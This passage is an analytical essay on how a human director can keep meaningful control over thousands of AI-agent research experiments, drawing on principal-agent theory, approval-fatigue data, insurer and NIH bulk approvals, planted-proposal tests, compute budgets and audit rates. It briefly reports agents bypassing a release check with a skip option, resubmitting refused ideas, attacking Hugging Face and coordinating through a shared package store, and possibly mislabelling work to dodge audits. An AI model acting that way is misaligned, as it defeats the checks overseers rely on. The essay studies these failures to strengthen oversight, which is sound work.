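If the agents want nearly the same things as the director, approving their proposals without reading them does little harm. But the director doesn't know *α*, and examining proposals closely is one of the main ways to estimate it and so to judge whether approving them unread is safe.

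In Aghion and Tirole's model, overloading the boss has a benefit. Subordinates put more effort into their proposals when they expect the boss to overrule fewer of them, which makes it worthwhile for a firm to hire more people than its head can properly supervise. The loss of control carries over to AI agents, but this benefit probably doesn't, because they have no obvious reason to work harder when nobody will review their proposals.

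Time pressure has much the same effect as overload. In another version of the model, the director can hold up a project to investigate it, but loses the profit it would have earned in the meantime. The shorter the project's useful life, the sooner the director stops investigating and signs, and if *α* is high enough, the director doesn't investigate at all. Having thousands of processors idle until they sign would put a director under the same pressure.

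An uninformed director still has some power. Aghion and Tirole's basic model assumes that the agent's favourite project never harms the director. They note that if some projects would do harm, and the agent can prove which ones, the director can refuse everything until the agent supplies the proof. For example, a director could refuse any direction that doesn't come with evidence that its test data are separate from its training data. The director doesn't need to understand the proposal to do this, but it works only for harms the director thought to name, and only if somebody can verify the evidence.

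### Whoever writes the proposals

Approvers can choose only among the options in front of them, which gives a lot of power to whoever writes the options. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied votes on local budgets in which officials make one proposal and voters can only accept or reject it. If voters reject it, a fallback applies, such as last year's budget or no budget. Officials who want to spend as much as possible will therefore propose the largest budget that a majority prefers to the fallback.

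The same logic applies to a single director. Suppose the director wants 50% of the company's computing power to go to making models faster, and the agents working on speed want 100%. If a refusal would leave the share at 20%, the agents can get 80%, because 80 is no further from 50 than 20 is. This assumes that the director minds too much and too little equally and says yes when indifferent. The largest share that can pass is then

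2 × (the share the director wants) − (the share after a refusal).

The director has approved the change, but the share is still 30 points away from what they wanted. The agents could get approval for a share of at most 60% if a refusal left it at 40%, and for as much as 100% if a refusal left it at zero.

A bad fallback therefore helps the proposer. In one of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, a highway department proposes a new bridge to replace an old one. The worse the old bridge, the more voters will agree to spend, and if it is bad enough they will approve a price that every one of them thinks too high. Romer and Rosenthal also warned that a reform then before the US Congress, which would have required federal programmes to justify their budgets from zero every few years, could increase spending on programmes that most members wouldn't want to lose. A director who requires fresh approval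 for every direction each week may be making the same mistake, because refusing leaves machines idle. If last week's approved work continues after a refusal, the director can refuse new proposals without idling the machines.

A single yes or no on the whole batch gives the proposer even more power. Suppose 475 of the 500 directions would each bring one unit of benefit and the other 25 would each do ten units of harm. Approving the batch brings a net gain of 225 units, so a sensible director prefers it to refusing everything, although rejecting only the 25 harmful directions would bring 475.

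Agents already shape the list of proposals at Meta. In the system that Li and colleagues describe, agents compare candidate ideas with the results of earlier experiments and rank them by expected gain, difficulty, risk and novelty. Researchers can add their own ideas, and each idea has a readable file with a testable hypothesis, so the agents don't have sole control of the list. But the agents learn to drop whole categories of ideas that keep failing. After six earlier improvements in a row failed on a new version of the model, an agent concluded, unprompted, that the new version already captured what they added, and the research moved to other kinds of ideas. The agent may well have been right, but a conclusion like that determines which proposals people see next, and it probably influences the research more than most approvals do.

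The director also relies on the summary attached to each proposal, which can leave out whatever would have changed the decision. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims differ enough from the boss's benefits from withholding information that would make the proposal easier to investigate.

### Approval at 97%

Programmers have made a great many rapid decisions of this kind while using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which in manual mode asks for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

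A 97% approval rate would be perfect if 3% of commands were dangerous and users refused exactly those. To find out what users miss, Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is called *approval fatigue*, and a director with 500 proposals to get through may experience it too.

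An AI classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It let 116 through, and the human testers had refused only six of those. Human approval after the classifier would therefore have caught only about one in 20 of the dangerous commands it missed.

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making the classifier the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, and people probably take more care with systems they depend on. The classifier may also be less reliable in practice, since an earlier version missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. But these weaknesses would have to be very large to turn 13.6% into an acceptable figure.

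Many users no longer approve each command individually. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written standing rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

More encouragingly, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude sets out before starting work. A research direction is much more like a plan than a single command, so directors may read proposals more carefully than programmers read permission requests. However, users can reject a plan because they want something different, and the rejection rate doesn't show how many bad plans they accept. They also see plans one at a time, and nobody knows whether they would still reject 39% in a batch of 500.

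### A signature every 1.2 seconds

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna signed decisions at about the speed that a director of 10,000 experiments would need. An algorithm compared each diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna considered appropriate for it, and doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. In 2023 ProPublica reported, from internal records, that the doctors had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 refusals took ten seconds.

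Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings.

The signatures at Cigna denied patients' claims, whereas a director's would let the agents' work go ahead. In both cases, though, the person who signs may have very little to do with the decision. Cigna officials made the real decisions when they chose what went on the list, and the signatures that followed were a formality. In 2014, for example, officials considered adding a test for nerve damage. They estimated that this would turn down 17,800 claims a year that the company had been paying, save $2.4 million and annoy customers, and they added it.

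A list can still be wrong in a particular case. Cigna refused to cover a blood test for one patient, who turned out to have the vitamin deficiency his doctor suspected. He appealed until an outside reviewer overturned the refusal, seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. No patient will complain about a bad research direction, so an organization that approves directions by rule has to look for its own mistakes.

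### Ten minutes for 1,897 grant applications

The best defence of bulk approval is that respectable institutions rely on it. Company boards pass routine business in a single vote, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which spends tens of billions of dollars a year on medical research, does the same with grant applications. Each application goes first to a *study section*, a panel of scientists who judge its merit, and then to an advisory council. NIH's *Podcast Advisory Councils Transcript* explains that councils discuss only a small subset of applications individually. They generally agree with the study sections on the rest in a single vote, which NIH calls an *en bloc* vote.

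NIGMS's *Advisory Council Minutes, February 5, 2026* (2026) records a ten-minute closed session of the council for general medical sciences. The council considered 1,897 applications requesting $837 million and recommended all of them, an average of about a third of a second each. Its next closed session took 20 minutes, and it recommended all 1,764 applications, according to NIGMS's *Advisory Council Minutes, May 21, 2026* (2026). NHLBI's *National Heart, Lung, and Blood Advisory Council December 2025 Meeting Summary* (2025) reports 3,203 recommendations for requests totalling $9.7 billion.

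NIH's councils moved faster than Cigna's doctors, but people still control NIH's spending. Scientists in the relevant fields have already read and scored the applications. Council members see summaries of those reviews before the meeting, and their task under NCATS's *General Council Operating Procedures* is to consider whether the review was adequate, which is much less work than reviewing the science again. Some categories get special attention, including applications from researchers who already have a lot of funding. The vote also doesn't award money. According to NIH's *Mark Your Calendars* (2026), councils recommend which applications are suitable for consideration, and institute directors then decide. Councils occasionally find an application unsuitable.

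Bulk approval works here because most of the control comes from other steps in the process. The council recommended all 3,661 applications, but an inattentive council would have done the same, so the vote is little evidence of control. How well bulk approval works depends on the study sections, which review proposals first. Suppose 25 of 500 proposals are bad and the study sections remove 80% of the bad ones. A council that approves everything else lets through five bad proposals, about 1% of those it approves. If the study sections remove only 40%, the council lets through 15, or about 3%, but the minutes of the meeting would be the same in both cases.

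NIH's first level of review has been under strain. After the 2025 government shutdown, NIH (2025) told study sections to discuss a smaller share of applications in most meetings, because it expected nearly 100,000 applications that year. It promised that the changes would not substantially degrade the review. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* extends some of these changes, with more than 35,000 applications already under review for the January 2027 councils. In the open part of the May meeting, council members asked how the institute would treat competitive applications that study sections hadn't discussed. Asking this probably did more for oversight than casting individual votes, because the members were checking whether they could still rely on the earlier review.

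A director who wants to approve agents' proposals the way NIH's councils do therefore needs an equivalent of NIH's study sections. Agents that run on the same model as the proposers would be a weak substitute because they are likely to share the proposers' blind spots.

### What the law counts as a human decision

Patients sued Cigna over its batch refusals. Cigna argued that because its doctors used the algorithm, they made the decisions, as its health plans required. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd disagreed. In his reading, the plans' plain wording requires a medical director to determine what is necessary, so an algorithm can't make that decision even if "a medical director pushes the button".

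The ruling only allowed part of the case to continue, and the judge has not decided what Cigna's doctors did. The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) schedules filings into March 2027 on whether the case can become a class action. An AI company could still face the same argument if its safety policy promises that a person will decide on every risky experiment, because signing off on a batch may not keep that promise.

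European data-protection law has dealt with this problem for longer. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on somebody. A company could easily escape this rule if any human signature were enough, so European regulators' guidance requires oversight to be more than a "token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the restrictions on automated decisions but wrote a similar test into law, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement".

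Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly, override them, stop them, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The article is mainly about what overseers are able to do, and someone with all these abilities could still approve everything without reading it. The data-protection guidance addresses that problem more directly.

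These rules weren't written for directors of AI experiments. The data-protection rules concern decisions about individual people, and the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market. The rules are still a good guide to what a meaningful approval requires. By their standards, a director with 29 seconds per proposal has the authority to change each decision and perhaps the competence, but not enough time to consider all the relevant data. Because the rules don't set a minimum time or refusal rate, an organization needs another way to find out whether its approvals are meaningful.

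### Planting bad proposals

An organization can test a director's approvals as it would test an AI reviewer, by planting bad proposals in the weekly batch and counting how many the director rejects. If 25 of the 500 directions are bad, a director who catches 20% of them approves 20, while one who catches 80% approves five. Airports test their security staff similarly, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

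The test also has to include how many good proposals the director refuses. A director who refuses every fifth proposal without reading any will, on average, refuse 20% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones (95 of 475). The useful figure is the difference between the two refusal rates, which is zero for this director.

Twenty-five planted proposals are enough to tell a careful director from a careless one. A director who catches 20 of them probably has a true catch rate between 59% and 93%, and one who catches five probably has a rate between 7% and 41%. Distinguishing 70% from 80% would take several hundred planted proposals, which the organization could collect over a few months. Reviewing 25 extra proposals takes about 12 minutes of a four-hour morning.

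The kind of bad proposals planted to test the director matters more than their number. Some could break a written rule, for example by training on test data, but software could catch many of those. Others should be technically sound but pursue something the director doesn't want, such as raising a score on medical questions by making answers twice as long. These test the part of the decision that is hardest to delegate, and only a person who knows the director's aims can write them. The agents that write the real proposals shouldn't write the planted ones, because they are likely to leave out faults they don't recognize.

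The planted proposals should also appear throughout the batch. If directors tire as Anthropic's testers did, they will catch far fewer near the end. Repeating the test with batches of 50, 100 and 500 would show how many proposals a director can approve before the catch rate falls below an acceptable level. The organization could limit its batches to that number.

Even a good result somewhat overstates how well directors catch bad proposals in normal work. Directors who know about the test will read more carefully, and the batch will contain more bad proposals than usual, which helps keep them alert. An organization can maintain that alertness by planting a few bad proposals every week, but it has to make sure that an approved plant never runs. Anthropic did this by changing only the text that testers saw, so approving the dangerous command had no effect.

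### When one approval can cover many directions

Bulk approval can be real control if, before seeing the batch, the director writes the criteria that proposals have to meet. At Cigna, the people who wrote the list controlled the outcome, and a director who writes the criteria can do the same. A director who reads 500 persuasive proposals before deciding what counts as a good one will probably end up with criteria that fit the proposals.

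Criteria also need to state what an approval covers. Anthropic found that in most cases where its classifier missed a dangerous action, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's history. An approval of "better medical answers" is at least as open to misunderstanding. It could specify the data and computing power that the agents may use, and anything else would need a new decision.

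One decision can cover many directions more safely if they are alike. If 400 of the 500 proposals test the same change on different datasets, the director has one question to answer about those 400, and reading three or four may be enough to answer it. Five hundred unrelated proposals require 500 judgements, however the director records them. Software can group similar proposals, but somebody should check each group for outliers, since a proposal that differs from the others in only one setting is easy to miss.

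Mistakes also have to be reversible. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which a subordinate goes ahead without approval and the boss can stop the project later at some loss. The boss will then intervene only if the project does more harm than stopping it would. This works well for small experiments. If each of 20 bad directions wastes $500 of computing before anyone notices, the loss is $10,000, which may be less than the cost of reviewing all 500 proposals properly. It doesn't work for a direction that would release private data or change the model that reviews later experiments. Directions like these should be decided on individually.

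The director also needs to see what the agents left out. A random sample of ten discarded ideas each week would give some protection against a ranking that consistently hides one kind of research. For the largest directions, the agents could offer two or three versions of different sizes and say what will happen if the director refuses them all. In the example with computing power, a director who could choose between 30%, 50% and 80% would pick 50%, so the agents could no longer extract 80%.

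Finally, a director has to refuse some proposals, and those proposals have to stay refused. A long run without refusals could mean that the director isn't reading the proposals. It could also mean, as Aghion and Tirole point out, that subordinates have stopped proposing things they expect the boss to reject, which would be a sign of strong control. Planting proposals that should be refused can show which explanation is right.

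Refusing a research direction has little effect if agents can resubmit the same idea in different words. If a director catches a bad direction 80% of the time, and agents submit it in five versions that the director judges independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 67%. An agent may do this without bad intentions, because it doesn't know the idea was already refused. Other agents know about a refusal and try to get around it. In one incident that Anthropic describes, a check stopped an agent from releasing some software, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. The organization therefore needs a record of refused ideas that all agents can read, and software that withholds computing power from refused directions.

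## Controlling compute, limits and stopping instead of single experiments

Withholding computing power stops an experiment even if nobody has read its proposal. A director can control all 10,000 experiments at once this way, by setting the conditions agents work under and letting them choose the experiments. The director decides the goal, how much computing power the agents get, which actions are forbidden, which events agents must bring to a person, and when work must stop.

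For a project on medical questions, the goal might be fewer wrong answers at the same length and in every language the model supports. The agents get $500,000 of computing a week, with no more than $500 for any one experiment. They are not allowed to access the internet, read the final test questions or change the scoring code. A person has to see any result before it changes a model that other agents use. Work stops when the money runs out or when a day's audits find too many faults. A director could write these rules in a morning, and they would apply to every experiment, however many the agents ran.

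Software should enforce as many of these conditions as it can. Asaria and colleagues cite a study of AI agents in simulated markets, where enforced rules cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while written instructions against collusion brought no reliable improvement. Written instructions did much better in Ghosh's programming tests, so they are worth having. But a spending limit works even on an agent that ignores its instructions.

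The wording of the goal matters too. Asaria and colleagues prefer to give agents a purpose, such as advancing a field, because an agent with a fixed target may do anything to reach it. Some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing test goals that nobody could achieve. Asaria and colleagues also asked a group of agents for a combinatorics proof that could be checked by hand, though such a proof may be out of reach. The agents found no proof, did not fabricate one, and reported where each method got stuck. One test is weak evidence, but it is easy to add "report what you find" to the agents' instructions.

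### Ten thousand researchers and a mayor

Asaria and colleagues built this kind of control into Research City, a population of AI agents that one person governs. A few hundred of the agents are principal investigators, who lead projects and keep their identities and memories between projects. Some propose risky ideas, some extend results that look promising, and others try to refute what the rest have found. Their labs compete for a single pool of credit measured in dollars of computing.

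The human governor, called the mayor, controls the city in four ways. The mayor writes calls for proposals, each with a brief, a budget and a time horizon, and chooses which labs to invite. The mayor also writes the instructions for the AI judges that review the proposals, and decides how much credit the city has.

When a call opens, every principal investigator in the invited labs writes either a proposal or a reasoned refusal. Three judges score each proposal separately. One asks whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work justifies the resources it needs, and the third whether the risk is worth taking. Grants go to the highest-ranked proposals until the budget runs out. Each winner then directs around 100 agents and delivers a report that traces every number to its origin. The mayor assigns no tasks and doesn't need to do anything between opening a call and receiving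 results.

About ten thousand agents have done research in the city. Over several funding calls, the labs submitted about 150 proposals, and a few dozen won grants. A person can read a few dozen reports in a couple of days, so the mayor's job is manageable, but only because the mayor doesn't see the experiments themselves.

The mayor first asked the labs to improve the pretraining of language models, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, but didn't specify a technique. After reading the literature, the labs proposed to study growth, which means building a model from a smaller trained one instead of starting from scratch. One lab measured a small gain but couldn't say whether the compute used to train the small model should count against it. Another found that whether growth helped depended on how that compute was counted.

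In response to a later call, a lab that had no part in the early work offered to rebuild the whole training pipeline and count the small model's training compute toward the grown model's total. It reported that growth reached the same quality with about 30% less compute. The three runs of each version differed far less than the two versions did, so a lucky seed is unlikely to explain the result. The 30% saving is promising but not settled, because several labs tested the same claim and did not all reach the same answer, and nobody outside has reviewed the papers. The mayor has opened another call to settle the matter.

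### Who was steering?

Although the mayor chose pretraining, the labs chose growth. The mayor based each later call on the labs' papers, so the calls narrowed along with the labs' interests. Asaria and colleagues acknowledge that the detail in the calls came from the papers.

This isn't necessarily a failure, because human funding agencies also read what scientists publish before deciding what to fund next. The mayor also had some control. When the mayor issued an open call with no set direction, labs proposed topics unrelated to growth, which suggests that the earlier calls had kept the work on one subject. The mayor could also have stopped funding work on growth at any point. But the agents wrote both the proposals and the papers that prompted the calls, so they had the proposer's advantage both when the mayor chose topics and when the mayor chose proposals.

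One could test how much of the steering is human by giving the city's papers to five people and having each write the next call. The more the five calls differ, the more the direction depends on the mayor's judgement rather than on the papers. One could also restart the city with the same direction but different labs. If the second city settles on something other than growth, the choice of labs mattered more than it seemed to.

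### Time on telescopes and supercomputers

People have long governed research by dividing up a scarce resource. Astronomers submitted 2,377 proposals for the James Webb Space Telescope's fourth year of observations, asking for about nine times the hours available. Panels of astronomers ranked the proposals, and the director of the institute that runs the telescope made the final choice. The US Department of Energy allocates around 60% of the time on its largest supercomputers through its INCITE programme, in blocks of computing hours. Each team chooses its own jobs, which lose priority once the team has used up its block.

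Some limits apply to every proposal, however good. Operators don't normally point the Hubble Space Telescope within about 50 degrees of the Sun, because sunlight could damage it. An observatory can enforce a rule like this without understanding the science, and a director of automated experiments should look for similar rules.

Telescope committees know more about what they are approving than the mayor does, because astronomers have to name their targets and exposures in advance. A grant in Research City covers work that about 100 agents will decide on as they go. Astronomers also spend days or weeks on a proposal, which limits how many they submit. Agents can write one with almost no effort, and one small call in Research City drew close to a hundred proposals. Asaria and colleagues suggest charging for applications, limiting the number per lab or sorting proposals before the full review.

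Committees also tend to prefer safe proposals. In 1995 Robert Williams, who ran Hubble's science institute, pointed the telescope at an apparently empty patch of sky for ten days, against the advice of some prominent astronomers. The picture showed about 3,000 galaxies and became one of Hubble's most important. Williams didn't need a panel's approval because the institute's director controls a share of the observing time. A director of AI experiments could reserve a tenth of the compute for ideas that the reviewers, human or AI, rank low.

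### Running only what reviewers can sample

A computing budget can also keep the number of experiments in proportion to the number of audits. If the director wants reviewers to audit at least a certain share of the work, then

experiments per day ≤ audits per day / required audit share.

Five reviewers who together complete 60 audits a day can cover 3% of 2,000 daily experiments. Covering the same share of 10,000 would take 300 audits a day, or 25 reviewers.

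Slowing down doesn't make a day's sample more informative, but it reduces how much unsound work piles up before anyone finds out. If 1% of experiments are faulty and reviewers spot 60% of the faults, a 95% chance of finding one takes 498 audits. The number of experiments that agents complete in the meantime is

audits needed / audit share.

At 3% this comes to 16,600 experiments, of which 166 are faulty. With 10,000 experiments a day, the same reviewers can audit only 0.6%, and the total rises to 83,000, of which 830 are faulty. A director can choose the audit share by deciding how many experiments the organization could tolerate rechecking. If it could tolerate 16,600 but not 83,000, it needs to audit 3%.

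A higher share also makes repeated cheating easier to catch. An agent that cheats in 100 experiments has about an 84% chance of being caught at least once, compared with 30% at the lower share.

Experiments that could affect other agents' work need more scrutiny than the rest. If reviewers audit 20% of these experiments and 1% of the others, 60 audits are enough for 100 of the first kind and 4,000 of the second. The organization can then run about twice as many experiments as it could with a flat 3% audit rate. This requires a reliable way to tell the two kinds apart, and agents trying to avoid audits may label their work as harmless.

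### What the lost speed costs

How much is lost by cutting 10,000 experiments to 2,000 depends on what the search is for. Suppose the director wants only the single best change, the real effects have a standard deviation of half a point, and the noise has a standard deviation of one point. The change that scores best out of 10,000 then has a real gain of about 0.86 points on average, compared with about 0.77 for the top scorer out of 2,000, so running 80% fewer experiments loses about a tenth of the improvement.

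The organization could also use the spare compute to run each of the 2,000 experiments five times. Averaging five runs reduces the noise, so fewer ideas reach the top of the ranking by luck, and the winner's true gain is about 1.3 points. The smaller search finds a better change than the larger one did with the same amount of compute. One audit can cover all five runs, since they share code and data.

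This is the most favourable case for slowing down. A director who wants to find every useful change will find only a fifth as many by running a fifth of the experiments. Large effects are also easy to see in a single run, so repeating those experiments gains little. The calculation also treats ideas as unrelated, whereas in much research each result suggests the next experiment.

*At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarizes Anthropic's October study of its own workforce. Interactive Claude sessions spent about 80% of their time idle, waiting for somebody to answer. Engineers were committing code at five times the rate of six months earlier. If the hours spent on review had stayed the same, the share of code that people reviewed would have fallen to a fifth of its earlier level.

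The 80% figure probably overstates the loss. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, points out that it includes time when people have gone home for the night. Somebody who works 40 hours a week is away for 76% of the week, so a session left open all week would be idle most of the time even if its owner answered every question immediately.

### Keeping the agenda and the computing with people

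Asaria and colleagues regard Research City's pool of processors as the natural point of human control over AI research that improves its own methods. Agents could rewrite the calls, invitations and judges' instructions, because these are text, but they can't add processors. Nobody has yet asked the agents to improve the city's institutions, so this is untested.

The case for people keeping these decisions is clear inside AI companies, where agents have made it harder to choose what to work on. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports far more new ideas, tools and initiatives than it can pursue. Somebody has to decide which of them get compute, and a person who leaves that to agents gives up most of their control over the research agenda.

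Outsiders can see very little of these decisions, but several proposals would change that. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much AI research the company's models do, how well it oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026) gives the first results. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, and no work was fully autonomous. During one week in July, 6% of the computing for AI research went to safety research. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers computing one of the easiest inputs to verify and a possible lever for slowing AI development.

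Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies regularly publish how they divide their computing, for example every two weeks. Each company would log every job with its owner and the agent that started it, then separate work that makes models more capable from work that doesn't. An outside auditor would check the result. In their example, a company that agrees to slow down cuts capabilities research from 66% to 20% of its computing. They don't think the basic version could withstand a company that wanted to cheat, but they estimate that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

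They suggest putting these disclosures first in the safety frameworks required by California's SB 53. Since January 2026, the law has required the largest developers to publish such a framework and explain how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Companies still decide who sets the research agenda and divides the computing, so a company could let agents do both and still comply. Anthropic's proposal for legislation, from June 2026, would require developers to test their most powerful models, admit outside evaluators and publish risks and incidents. Park's summary of the proposed duties doesn't include any decision that a person has to make.

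Companies' safety frameworks focus on thresholds. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI promised that if a model could fully automate AI research, the company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's July 2026 policy has a threshold for dramatically faster progress. Cotra explains that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason.

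It is hard to know when a company has reached a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, Cotra wrote that she thought Anthropic had passed the acceleration threshold as well. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. A director who sets stopping conditions faces the same problem on a smaller scale. "Stop if the agents get too far ahead" is of little use until somebody has decided how to measure this and who will do it.

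### Measuring whether review keeps pace

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define an *oversight gap* as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. They propose 14 measures of automation and its effects, several of which would show whether the gap is growing.

The most direct measure is to take a random sample of agents' work, such as code changes and analyses, and record how each piece was reviewed, what defects it turned out to have and how long they took to surface. If closely reviewed work has as many defects found late as work that reviewers only glanced at, the close review may be achieving nothing. But people usually review the riskiest work most closely, so a fair comparison needs similar pieces of work, or close review assigned at random. Chan and colleagues rate this measure as fairly hard to carry out,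 partly because scientists often disagree about what counts as a defect.

Other measures are easier. A company could track how researchers divide their time between doing research and checking agents' output, list what agents may do without approval, and survey staff about AI's part in important decisions, including how to divide computing among teams. Staff would report whether AI wrote the options they chose from and whether they adopted its recommendations largely unchanged. This comes close to measuring AI's real authority, though researchers may not want to admit how much they rely on an agent. Chan and colleagues would be especially worried if AI's role in major decisions and the defects in its work rose together.

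In another test, a company instructs an agent to sabotage experiments in a safe copy of its systems and counts how often the normal checks catch it. Anthropic's published figures show why this test is needed. In August, about 30,000 agents were active at once on its busiest internal platform. Monitoring covered all of their actions and blocked 0.002%, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week. Such a low block rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss a lot. Park notes that outsiders can't tell which without knowing how often the monitors catch known misbehaviour.

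### Where a budget fails

A limit on compute can miss important experiments, because they often need little compute. Anthropic's agents far outperformed two researchers in the supervision project while spending only about $18,000. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe how researchers redirected a drug-discovery model to look for toxicity, and it proposed tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules, including known nerve agents, in under six hours.

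Audits that select projects by how much computing they use are also likely to miss small ones. Dean and Larsen's disclosures would describe perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to their computing. A project with 0.01% of the total computing for such projects would have about a 0.3% chance of appearing. A director should therefore sort experiments by what their results could change, and use the amount of computing as only one of several criteria.

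A fixed budget also doesn't fix the amount of research, because the agents can make training cheaper even though they can't add to the budget. If Research City's 30% saving is real, the same budget can train about 43% more models of the same quality. A director who wants to limit the pace of research would have to lower the budget as methods improve, or limit the number of experiments directly.

Agents can also do harm without exceeding their budgets. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through a shared store of software packages that nobody had expected them to use for communication. Something similar happened on a small scale in Research City, when an agent listed the jobs running on the shared machines, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results. The labs had separate identities but used the same infrastructure. A limit protects only the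 resources its designers thought to include, so organizations should keep agents on separate machines where they can and have people look for ways around the limits.

The usual argument against these controls is competition. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who leads. A wider pause would need several leading companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Verification would be difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. The companies would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Park reports that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

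The argument is much stronger against a pause than against an audit limit. A company that replaces 10,000 single runs with 2,000 repeated ones may lose nothing, at least when it is looking for one good change. Where a limit does slow progress, managers will be tempted to lower the audit share a little at a time, from 3% to 2% to 1%. Publishing the share would make these reductions harder to hide.

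### Stopping when nobody is watching

The right to stop the work does little good if nobody notices a reason to use it. Agents can ask for attention, but an Anthropic engineer quoted by Fortin compared managing them to looking after small children, who fuss as much about an unopened drink as about a cut finger. Neely recommends fewer requests, a second check by a different system and a short list of actions that are never approved automatically. For experiments, that list might include releasing data, training a model that customers will use and changing the monitors.

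The director can also make stopping the default. In Research City, grants have a fixed budget, so a project that nobody renews runs out of money. Shorter grants limit how long a bad project can continue, but they require the director to make more decisions. A director who spends half an hour on each of 30 weekly renewals has 15 hours of work a week, which is heavy but possible, while renewing 10,000 experiments individually would be impossible.

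Another option is a gate that stops work automatically when audits find too many faults, for example three or more in a day's 60 audits. If reviewers spot every fault, this gate would stop work needlessly on about 2% of days when the true fault rate is 1%, and would stop it on about 95% of days if the rate rose to 10%. A limit of one fault would catch smaller increases but would stop work on 45% of days at the 1% rate, and people would soon switch it off. The gate still depends on people to find the faults, but it doesn't depend on anyone having the courage to stop an expensive project.

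### Control without keeping up

Gusev and Bernal Neira expect people to fall behind agents in ability as well as in reading speed, and don't think anyone can slow the agents down. They still believe people can stay in control, because control doesn't require keeping up. For example, people decide what chess programs are for, even though no chess player can follow one.

Gusev and Bernal Neira acknowledge that the comparison with chess is limited, because nothing depends on the outcome of a chess game. They give four reasons for not simply giving up human control of research. A correct result can be dangerous, and checking it for errors won't reveal the danger. People who don't understand a field can't tell when it is heading in the wrong direction. If people don't choose the direction, the agents and the few organizations that run them will. And a field that has stopped training experts can't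 quickly produce new ones when they are needed.

In their view, control requires machine checks and AI review with a known error rate, so that people can trust results without understanding them. People must set the goals of a run and be able to stop it. Enough of them must understand the field to audit a sample, recognize a shared error and judge where the work should go. Control also requires guardrails where a correct result could do harm. These can limit the use of things few actors have access to, such as the most capable models, dangerous materials and the largest computations, or they can apply when somebody decides whether to use a result. For example, an organization can keep a new training method out of its main model until a person understands it, even if agents discovered it in an afternoon.

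Gusev and Bernal Neira also want institutions to decide in advance what they will do when agents reach a given level. A director might commit to accepting an AI's reviews of routine experiments, with no human reading, once the AI has caught 95% of planted faults in three tests in a row. The commitment should also cover what happens if the next model catches only 80%.

Gusev and Bernal Neira argue persuasively that a person can control research without reading most of it, but they are less convincing on whether the conditions for this will hold. They admit that they don't know how to build guardrails that last, and that agents may eventually take over auditing and steering too. Their claim that nobody can control the pace of production is about the world as a whole, where anyone with access to a model can start a run. An organization can still decide how many experiments its own agents run.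 If it doesn't, its experts will be able to audit a smaller and smaller share of the work.

Gusev and Bernal Neira's most practical recommendation is to invest in more people who understand the field, although spending the same money on computing produces more results. At a 3% audit share, each additional reviewer who completes 12 audits a day allows agents to run another 400 experiments a day. But reviewers learned to recognize a bad experiment largely by running experiments themselves, and Gusev and Bernal Neira don't yet know how to teach this skill to people whose agents run all their experiments.
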